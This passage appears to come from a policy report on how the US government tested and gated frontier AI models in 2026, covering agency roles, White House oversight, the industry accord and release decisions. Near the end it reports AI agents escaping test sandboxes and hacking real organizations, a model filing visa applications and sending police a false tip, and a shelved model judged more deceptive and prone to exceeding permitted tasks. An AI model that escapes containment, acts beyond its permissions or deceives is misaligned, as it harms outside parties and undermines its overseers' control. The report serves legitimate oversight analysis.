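Liu expects published criteria to help smaller firms, but the security requirement could easily shut out the rural hospitals and local utilities that the order mentions. Dropping the requirement would be a mistake, because unauthorized users reached Mythos through an outside vendor's systems in April 2026, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity center, Cal-CSIC. It would be better to let a well-protected organization, perhaps CISA or a body like WaterISAC, run the model for small operators. Most hospitals can't repair the software they buy, so they gain more when its maker gets early access than when they do.

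Officials have good reasons to keep some discretion. They may know from secret intelligence that a foreign government is preparing to attack a particular industry, and want to give companies in it a model at short notice. A public points system might reward organizations that are good at filling in applications. Thieves would learn from a public list of partners where to look for an unreleased model.

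These are reasons to keep names and individual decisions private, but not the general requirements, which don't reveal who holds a model or which threats worry officials. The requirements could include an exception for emergencies and oblige officials to record why they used it. If the requirements were public, a rejected applicant could at least learn which one it failed to meet.

Liu estimates that the proposal would cost $2.5 million at first and less than $1 million a year afterward, which is little by federal standards. But the initial sum is a quarter of what CAISI receives annually, so NIST would probably need extra money. NIST's criteria wouldn't bind anyone unless the White House included them in the framework and the developers agreed to use them.

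## White House offices and the chain of command

Liu's criteria would need the White House's support, as would most changes to how federal agencies test AI. Two White House offices regularly work on the subject: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which advises the president on cybersecurity, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises on science and technology. They coordinate what agencies do and run no tests, but during 2026 their directors moved closer to managing CAISI. That October, President Trump created a task force to coordinate federal work on AI.

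### Two offices without testers

Congress created OSTP through the National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act of 1976. Its director, Michael Kratsios, is also the president's science adviser. EO 14409 requires the NSA's director to consult him in that role. OSTP led the drafting of the 2025 AI Action Plan and oversees how agencies carry it out, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The plan gave CAISI some of its tasks, so Kratsios had some influence over the center well before anyone proposed moving its staff.

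ONCD is much younger, dating from the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. Its director is the president's main adviser on cybersecurity policy and checks whether agencies' cyber budgets fit the national strategy. The director can object to a spending plan but can't order the NSA or CISA to run a particular test. ONCD is also short of technical staff. In June 2026 the head of policy under National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was planning to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

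Because statutes created both offices, a president can't abolish them by order, but can easily work around them. According to Axios, the officials running AI policy in June were Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council. Cairncross was in a dispute with Bessent. He thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together. If the reports are right, Cairncross's office, which is supposed to coordinate cyber policy, was having trouble working with the Treasury, which is in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws.

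### What became of the 2024 assignments

In October 2024, President Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security (NSM-25) that divided testing among agencies by expertise. The AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, became the main government contact for developers and arranged voluntary tests before and after release. The NSA's AI Security Center had to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks. The Energy Department, mainly through NNSA, had to do the same for nuclear and radiological dangers.

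None of these assignments is still in force, because NSPM-11, the directive President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, "rescinds and replaces" the earlier memorandum and its accompanying guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the directive says the old memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dependent on single suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to fast adoption.

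The new directive does not repeat those assignments. President Trump did not address it to the Commerce Secretary, and its text mentions neither NIST nor CAISI. Its main testing provision gave the Defense Department, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Kratsios and Cairncross were to review the methods before publication.

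The directive covers AI that soldiers and intelligence officers use, so its tests check whether a system is reliable, secure and under its operators' control. The 2024 memorandum also addressed what a hostile user could do with a commercial model. A model that follows instructions dependably could do well on the directive's tests and still be very useful to a hacker.

| Agency | Task under the 2024 memorandum | Closest task in NSPM-11 | What the work rests on now |
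|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce) | Main contact for developers; voluntary tests before and after release | None | Agreements with developers and the Commerce Secretary's instructions |
| NSA (Defense) | Classified tests of hacking ability | Standard test methods for national security AI; joint red-teaming with willing companies | EO 14409 |
| Energy Department | Classified tests for nuclear and radiological danger | Joint red-teaming with willing companies; AI for national security under the Genesis Mission | Its powers over nuclear secrets and its own arrangements with developers |

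The NSA gained influence relative to CAISI. EO 14409 had already assigned the NSA a decision and a role in designing a classified benchmark. CAISI kept its agreements but lost the presidential instruction that made it the developers' main contact. That could cause confusion when the NSA, the Treasury and CAISI all want to talk to the same company. NSPM-11 requires the agencies it covers to coordinate their dealings with industry, but only "when practicable".

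The Energy Department's role is less certain. The directive preserves powers that agencies have by law, so the department can still act under the Atomic Energy Act, but nothing in the published text requires it to test commercial models for nuclear danger. President Trump also ordered a classified annex, due in early September, which might include that requirement.

Under NSPM-11, the government could still test a company's models after ending its military contracts. The directive requires agencies to end national security contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, one of which is that no supplier should be able to switch off an AI system the military relies on. Agency heads may make exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", and must report each one to Kratsios and the national security adviser. Without the exception for testing, a dispute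 like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon might cut testers off from some of the most capable models in the country.

### From co-management to informal reporting

By early May 2026, the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In about April, Lutnick had apparently invited two White House officials, Kratsios and Cairncross, to run CAISI with him, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information.

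It is unclear whether Kratsios and Cairncross accepted. If they did, the June instruction to stop publishing model reviews looks less like outside interference, because Cairncross, one of the officials behind it, would have been helping to run the center. But the arrangement can't have worked very smoothly, because in June Cairncross and Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, were each holding their own technical meetings in Washington.

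On October 12, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made AI decisions. The account of Lutnick's invitation came from a senior Commerce official. Both accounts could be true, but each favors the side that gave it, since Lutnick shares control willingly in the Commerce version and the White House has to fix his department's mistakes in the other.

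In the latest account, an Associated Press report that ABC News carried on November 8, two former officials said that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, a looser arrangement than the one planned in October. The former officials knew about the continuing discussions and stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The report doesn't name the office or confirm that anyone moved. The October plan may have been delayed, scaled back or only partly carried out.

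Legally, CAISI is still part of NIST and the Commerce Secretary is still responsible for it. An informal arrangement doesn't change that, but it leaves staff without written rules on whose instructions to follow. If Raman wanted to send a finding to a developer and someone in the White House wanted to wait, a junior tester would have to guess who was in charge. Losing three senior people would also hurt a small center that has no permanent director.

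### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. None of the four works for the Commerce Department, which, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), managed the government's voluntary model reviews. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

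The group was to report to President Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Wiles has since left her job as chief of staff. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes her as the White House's undisputed manager of AI policy for eight months. Her departure matters because so much of the coordination depended on her personally. The group would report to her successor, who would not necessarily have her influence over the cabinet.

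The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends on February 12, 2027. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the group would assess risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation (AFP, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*).

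Its leaders have divided up some of the work. Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord that six companies signed in September. Michael is building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Kupor planned to begin by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

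That week, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the leaders nonetheless warned AI companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A presidential task force can't itself punish a company, so the warning has force only if a member uses their own agency's powers or persuades the president to act. Ferguson's commission, for instance, can sue companies for deceiving consumers.

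Clayton may be well placed to settle disputes, since the intelligence agencies are also rival organizations with different bosses. But the disagreements in this group are partly about what the government should do at all. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles had quietly encouraged some oversight, while Michael and White House adviser David Sacks worried that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. Kupor said everyone shared the president's view that "we need to win". He also suggested that the group might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies, which could again disperse the work the task force was meant to bring together.

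Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, supports the basic idea. He argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that the United States should lead in identifying new AI threats, and that self-regulation by companies can work only if they cooperate with the government and others. The task force could help with that cooperation, but it has no testers of its own, so it can't identify many technical threats without CAISI, the NSA and the national laboratories.

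### A risk report from the science council

At its first meeting, the task force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The report will cover three areas:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technology with both peaceful and harmful uses
- "model control and accountability"

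This is a much wider range than the classified hacking benchmark covers. The last area could include models that act against their developers' wishes, which a test of hacking skill might not reveal. A good report might therefore persuade the task force to widen the government's testing.

Sacks and Kratsios co-chair the council, whose members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team*. These executives know the technology well, but their companies make money from selling AI or the chips it runs on. Sacks also led the opposition to a 90-day testing period. For these reasons, a reassuring report from the council would need more outside checking than one that concludes the risks are serious, which industry would find unusually hard to dismiss.

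Kratsios directs OSTP, co-chairs the council that will assess the risks, and would supervise some of CAISI's senior officials under the October plan. This might help the council get CAISI's unpublished results, but he would also have influence over both the evidence and the report that relies on it.

### The formal and the reported lines

The table sets out who answers to whom on paper and what press accounts describe.

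| Function | Formal line | Reported practice |
|---|---|---|
| Running CAISI | CAISI → NIST director → Commerce Secretary → president | CAISI officials → a White House office, informally; a plan for three of them to report to Kratsios and Cairncross |
| Reviewing models under EO 14409 | NSA director makes the "determination" after consulting other officials | Commerce manages the reviews, and several officials take part |
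| Directing the NSA | NSA director → Defense Secretary → president, with the Director of National Intelligence overseeing its intelligence work | Clayton also coordinates AI policy through the task force |
| Testing for nuclear danger | NNSA → Energy Secretary → president | No reported change |
| Coordinating the agencies | ONCD and OSTP advise the president | Wiles until her departure; the task force from October |

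The most surprising difference is in the second row. NIST has only an advisory role under EO 14409, yet Curi's sources said in October that the Commerce Department was managing the reviews, and that these had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The simplest explanation is that CAISI deals with the developers because it already has agreements with them, while the NSA does the classified part of the reviews. The sources might also have meant CAISI's older tests, which companies can join without going through the NSA's scheme.

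In June, Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Bessent instead of the government's testers, although he doesn't directly oversee AI testing. Lutnick later signed the letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic. One of Axios' sources said companies trusted Bessent, and that seems to have mattered more than who was formally responsible. Bringing CAISI closer to the White House might make officials more likely to ask for a test before they act on a warning like Amazon's.

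### Speed against independence

Speed is a good argument for the move. A CAISI finding formally passes through NIST's director and the Commerce Secretary before it reaches the president, and the government may have a model for only 30 days or less. A CAISI official working next to Cairncross could brief the White House the same afternoon and explain what a score does and doesn't mean before anyone acts on it. The White House probably needs this help, because Cairncross's office is losing technical staff.

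ABC News reports that some people also argue the arrangement could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence seems likely, but more money is doubtful because Congress controls the budget and the White House would have to ask for an increase. The White House gave its own clearinghouse for software flaws no new funds, and it asked Congress to cut CISA's budget just as AI was making CISA's work harder. CAISI's supporters have reason to wait for a budget request before expecting the president's attention to lead to funding for more testers.

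Critics fear that officials will alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. In an Associated Press report, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would shape policy in the public's interest. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI result. But officials reportedly stopped the center from publishing its results while it was still wholly inside the Commerce Department, so keeping CAISI where it is would not be enough to protect it.

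The move could still make interference easier. A White House official who wants a gentler conclusion would no longer have to go through Lutnick or put the request in writing. The White House also has no inspector general to investigate pressure on staff, as the Commerce Department does. Developers might also worry about giving unreleased models to people who work for the president's closest advisers. Anthropic would have reason to hesitate, because it has been in open conflict with the administration.

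The federal highway safety agency, by comparison, crash-tests cars and publishes the results, as the same Associated Press report on ABC News points out. That agency also sits in a cabinet department and has a politically appointed head. The officials who supervise it would find it hard to hide a bad result because the public expects to see results for every car it tests. CAISI does not routinely publish its results in this way, so its independence depends much more on the restraint of whoever supervises it.

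The White House could still get test results quickly while allowing outside checks if CAISI's staff filed a dated technical finding with NIST before briefing anyone. Even if the finding stayed secret, an inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances could later compare it with what officials told the developer and the public.

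## Who decides whether a model is released

The developer decides, because no federal law requires a company to get permission before it offers a new AI model. A government tester who finds something alarming can report it but can't block the launch. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it relied on export-control law, and it is doubtful that the law reaches that far. At least two other times that year, the White House only asked a developer to limit access to a model, and neither company seems to have refused.

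### The text of section 3(c)

Section 3(c) of EO 14409 says that nothing in section 3 lets officials create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, at any stage from building a model to distributing it. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as authority to require approval before a company trains a model, posts its weights online or sells access to it.

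This also limits the effect of the NSA's label. A model becomes a "covered frontier model" only "for the purposes of this order", and the order attaches no duty to the label. The developer may then take part in the voluntary framework or release the model immediately without taking part.

But section 3(c) doesn't give developers a right to release their models. It is a guide for officials on how to read section 3, and under section 5 nobody can enforce the order in court. Section 3(c) also leaves officials free to make requests. An official who asks a developer for a two-week delay has not created a mandatory requirement, provided that the company can refuse without repercussions. The main dispute is whether companies can do that.

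### Requests and orders about Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic voluntarily limited Mythos Preview to its partners in Project Glasswing. OpenAI has a similar program, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. Until that summer, the two companies decided who could use such models and often included major business customers, according to a CNBC report reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

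The White House became involved that spring, when it asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to any more organizations. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, it apparently did so because officials worried that the model's hacking skills would get into the wrong hands and that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve both more customers and the government. The second worry is a customer's concern and has little to do with safety. An agency that relies on a model benefits when fewer people compete for it, so a request to limit access doesn't always mean the model is dangerous.

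The White House was also reportedly preparing guidance to let government agencies use Mythos, even though the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In these cases, officials never asked a developer to give the public more access than it had planned.

Transformer points out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no set threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that risked making a bad relationship worse. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The case is weak evidence of what happens when a company objects, because Anthropic had already chosen to restrict the model.

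In June, the Commerce Department went further and issued a legal order requiring a license for foreign users, which led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them. On June 26, the department let Mythos 5 return for what Anthropic called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

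The more powerful of the two models came back first. That makes sense if officials cared most about who was using a model, since it is easier to check a small group of defenders than the millions who might use Fable. Because Anthropic needed the department's consent to restore its product, officials could also set conditions on the release, a power the government lacks under EO 14409.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

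That month, before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed officials its plans and what the models could do. Two White House offices, ONCD and OSTP, then asked it to release them first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

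OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on June 24 that the company would do as the government had asked. The Information reported that he called this the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible. Two days later, OpenAI released the model to a limited group. Quartz reported that the company had told employees to expect 20 partners at first and that Amazon's Bedrock platform would be one way to access the model.

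It isn't clear how much say officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI said publicly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government (Fortune, 2026), which could mean it only sent a list. But Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo is probably closer to the truth, because OpenAI had to make the arrangement sound voluntary in public. However, Altman also had an unwelcome delay to explain to employees, and it was easy to blame the government.

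OpenAI complied, but it said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and others, according to Hiru News. The point about defenders is a good one. A limited launch helps the few organizations that get the model early, but most people who defend networks have to wait.

David Sacks also objected, warning that restricting access to the best American models departed from the strategy President Trump had announced a year earlier. Companies were unsure whom to deal with, since the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department.

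The restrictions on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, until OpenAI released it widely on July 9. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". If the changes made the model safer, they are a better argument for giving the government early access than the delay is. But it isn't clear what OpenAI changed, and Altman had good reason to flatter the officials who would handle the company's next launch.

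A White House official denied giving OpenAI a "green light" and told Axios that no such permission was necessary. The law does not require it, but OpenAI seems to have waited until officials were satisfied.

In mid-July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun choosing which companies and organizations could use the newest frontier models. The White House again said it didn't approve releases. These accounts predate the August framework, so they may describe a temporary practice. The order only has developers "collaborate" with the government on selecting partners, so if the practice continued, officials have a bigger role than the order describes.

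### A release that OpenAI canceled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

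This decision went further than the government's request about GPT-5.6, which only delayed a wide release. It shows that a developer's own tests can lead it to withhold a valuable product. But OpenAI itself set the standards and judged that the model had failed them. A company under more financial pressure might have released the same model with a warning, and no federal tester could have prevented it.

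The table lists the main decisions of 2026.

| Date | Model | What happened | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Anthropic limits it to partners | None known in the initial decision |
| Spring | Mythos Preview | White House seeks to stop further expansion | Request |
| June 12 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic withdraws both | Export-control order |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 | Some defenders regain access | Partial lifting of the order |
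| June 26 | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI starts with a small group | Request |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI releases it widely | Restrictions lifted; White House denies giving approval |
| September | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelves it | None known |

### What six companies promised

The September 29 accord covers how developers police themselves, and the companies that had to follow it largely wrote it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text.

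The other signatories were Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House lists as SpaceX in later statements. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, so the government may test its models before release, even though Microsoft hasn't made the accord's promises about auditors and board oversight.

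The accord has four parts, called layers. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. The companies did not agree to any dates until December 3, when they accepted several at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
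| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess the controls | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and oversee repairs | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The companies have committed to less than the dates suggest. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The deadline for hiring them is a month before the one for the minimum standards, so an auditor may have little to measure a company against at first. The White House statement calls these "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company can write its own. The companies promised only to "aim" for the board committees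 to meet by the end of January, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both described it as a start. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the promises into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

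The accord also has little to do with release decisions. Its auditors check whether a company's controls are working, not whether a particular model is safe enough to launch. They report to the board committee, and the published promises don't include sending the findings to the government. The committee could be important if its members were willing to confront management, since a board can usually overrule a chief executive. But the companies promised only that the committee would make sure reported problems were fixed.

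### Outside evaluators with inside access

Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these evaluators to the examiners bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

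OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations that test or study AI models. Each works on an agreed set of questions. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the organizations publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These rights are valuable because federal testers publish so little about unreleased American models. An evaluator who works alongside a company's staff can also see things a visiting tester would miss, such as how engineers respond to a failed test. But a critical report that comes out three weeks after a launch is too late to help customers decide whether to start using the model, so an evaluator who routinely agreed to delays would lose much of their influence.

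The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can restrict the bank, while METR can only describe what it sees. The developers also chose these evaluators and agreed the terms with them. The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so a company might try to count one of these arrangements toward its December deadline. That would save time, but an evaluator hired to study a few agreed questions wouldn't necessarily examine all the company's controls.

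### One model, day by day

To see how these arrangements fit together, suppose an American developer has signed the accord and has a testing agreement with CAISI. It offers the government the full 30 days of access to a new closed model, starting on day 1, and plans to give the model to 15 trusted partners on day 31 and to the public on day 61. Because the August framework is secret, the table relies on EO 14409 and press accounts of the framework.

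| Day | Event | Who knows | Who may advise | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days before access | Developer asks whether the model is covered | Developer and the officials who receive the request | CAISI, if it is already testing the model | Developer |
| 5 days before access | NSA director designates the model | Also the NSA's testers and the officials the director consults | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser, CISA director, other Defense Department officials | Developer |
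| 1 | Government access begins | Also a limited number of cleared government testers | Specialists from any agency allowed to take part | Developer |
| 12 | Testers make a severe finding | The testers and their superiors; the developer, if someone tells it | The same officials, and White House staff | Developer, unless another agency uses a separate legal power |
| 31 | Planned release to partners | Also the partners | Officials, including on the choice of partners | Developer, with the same exception |
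| 61 | Planned public release | Everyone | Anyone | Developer, with the same exception |

Suppose that on day 12 an NSA team discovers that the model, with only an internet connection, can break into control software used by power companies through a flaw nobody has reported. The team tells the NSA's director, who would presumably tell the National Cyber Director and the White House. CISA needs to know because it helps protect power companies, but the order has no rule for passing on such a finding. CAISI might not hear about it unless its staff were taking part in the review.

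The developer might not hear about it either, since officials could decide the details were too sensitive to share. But the company would then have no reason to delay the release, so officials who wanted a delay would more likely give a short warning to a few employees with security clearances. Those employees would have to judge a serious claim without seeing all the evidence, and they couldn't freely discuss it with colleagues.

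Classification could also shut out the people who are supposed to check the company. Without a clearance, an embedded evaluator couldn't read the finding, let alone publish it, and neither could the external auditor or most members of the board committee. A more alarming finding is therefore more likely to leave the release decision to a handful of executives.

Officials could start by dealing with the flaw itself, which doesn't require the developer's help. They could use the Treasury's clearinghouse to warn the maker of the control software, which might have a patch ready before day 31. But power companies can take much longer than that to install a patch, and the model might find another flaw in the same software next week.

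The developer could then train the model to refuse such attacks, add filters, drop some partners or push back the launch. All of this takes staff time, and it is unclear how freely the developer could use its own model during the 30 days. The framework reportedly limits employees' access to models under review. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), Nolan takes this to mean the company's employees, although other accounts suggest it means the government's. If Nolan is right, the developer's engineers could have trouble fixing the problem during the review.

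The developer could also decide that the NSA was exaggerating, and release the model to its 15 partners on day 31 as planned. That wouldn't break any rule in the order or the accord. Officials could ask it to reconsider or threaten to stop buying its products. They could also try requiring an export license, as they did in June. A public warning would be awkward, because the finding is classified and the warning would tell attackers which software to look at.

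### Can a company say no?

Critics argue that government requests amount to a veto. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. This criticism has considerable merit. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced its main rival to pull two products from the market. Officials did not need to mention that case for OpenAI to understand what might happen if it refused. The government is also a large customer, and developers will need its goodwill for future launches.

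The counterargument is that these really are requests. EO 14409 has no penalty for refusing, and the White House has repeatedly said that companies don't need its permission. OpenAI criticized the process publicly and still had its model on general sale within two weeks. Anthropic has shown that a company can survive official hostility. It rejected the Pentagon's terms for military use, and the administration designated it a supply chain risk, yet by spring investors were discussing a funding round that would value it at more than $900 billion. Those discussions took place before the June order took its best models offline.

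A White House request for a short delay is now hard for a large developer of closed models to refuse, and officials can use the delay to ask for changes. By asking, officials have delayed one model's general release by 13 days and apparently slowed the spread of another that its developer was already restricting. These results fall short of a veto, and nobody knows whether a large developer would accept a request to cancel a model for good, which would cost it far more.

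Officials have much less influence over other developers. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, and officials can't ask for a delay if they don't know a launch is coming. A small company with no government contracts also has less to lose. But some open-weight developers fear that customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval, according to Nolan.

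Informal pressure also works only when officials choose to apply it. A licensing law could require them to act on a severe finding and give the company a way to appeal. When officials rely on requests instead, a developer can face a delay without learning why, and a White House that wants to stay ahead of China can choose not to request a delay at all. In the hypothetical case, the National Cyber Director might respond to the NSA's finding on day 12 by calling the developer, or might decide that the launch was too important to delay.

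## Risks and events that no agency is assigned

In the hypothetical case, the NSA finds the flaw because EO 14409 gives it a role in testing how well models hack. For several other dangers, no public document gives any agency a similar role. The table shows which federal body has a written task for each kind of risk at each stage of a closed American model's life.

| Risk | Used only inside the company | Shortly before release | After release |
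|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | CAISI, if the developer offers the model | NSA, Treasury and CISA, if the developer takes part; CAISI, by agreement | CISA, for civilian government networks; Treasury, for software flaws |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department | Energy Department |
| Chemical and biological weapons | CAISI, if the developer offers the model | CAISI, by agreement | CAISI, by agreement |
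| Acting against instructions | None; voluntary guidance since October 2026 | None | None |

The last row has one exception. NSPM-11 ordered test methods for military and intelligence AI that cover whether a system stays under its operators' control, but there is no equivalent for commercial models.

### Agents that got out of their tests

AI agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Developers test them in sandboxes, computer environments meant to be closed off from the outside world. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes were possible.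 They could not be more exact, which suggests that monitoring was poor.

The tests under EO 14409 would probably not have prevented these breaches. They measure what a model can do when told to hack, but the agents broke into systems nobody had told them to attack. The breaches also happened during testing, and the government's 30 days with a model may not start until that testing is nearly over.

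The table shows whom the developers told about the best-known incidents and what the federal government is known to have done.

| Incident | Who learned of it, and when | Known federal response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | The public, by July 22; OpenAI also notified the EU | White House "monitoring"; FBI declines to comment |
| Anthropic models breach three companies | The public, in late July | None specific to the breaches |
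| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | The public, nearly two months later, after a newspaper asked | None known |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare statistics portal | The Australian government, a month after OpenAI discovered it | None known |
| Anthropic model files visa applications in May and August | State Department on October 8; Super Intelligence Force on October 9 | Task force demands disclosure and repairs |
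| Anthropic model sends police a false murder tip in July | Philadelphia police, in early October | Covered by the same demand |

No federal agency publicly took charge after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) reported that OpenAI expected such attacks to become more common. The White House was monitoring the breach on July 23, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). The FBI declined to comment that day, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026), which doesn't rule out an investigation. The White House finished its voluntary hacking tests soon afterward, but not in response to the breach, since their deadline had been set in June.

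The EU's AI Office had a clearer role. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, and the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, because it caused no deaths, injuries or serious damage to property, and the European Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents isn't binding.

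California requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Laws in New York and Illinois that take effect at the start of 2027 shorten the 15-day period to 72 hours but define incidents in essentially the same way, so they would probably not require developers to report a similar breach either.

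### The visa applications

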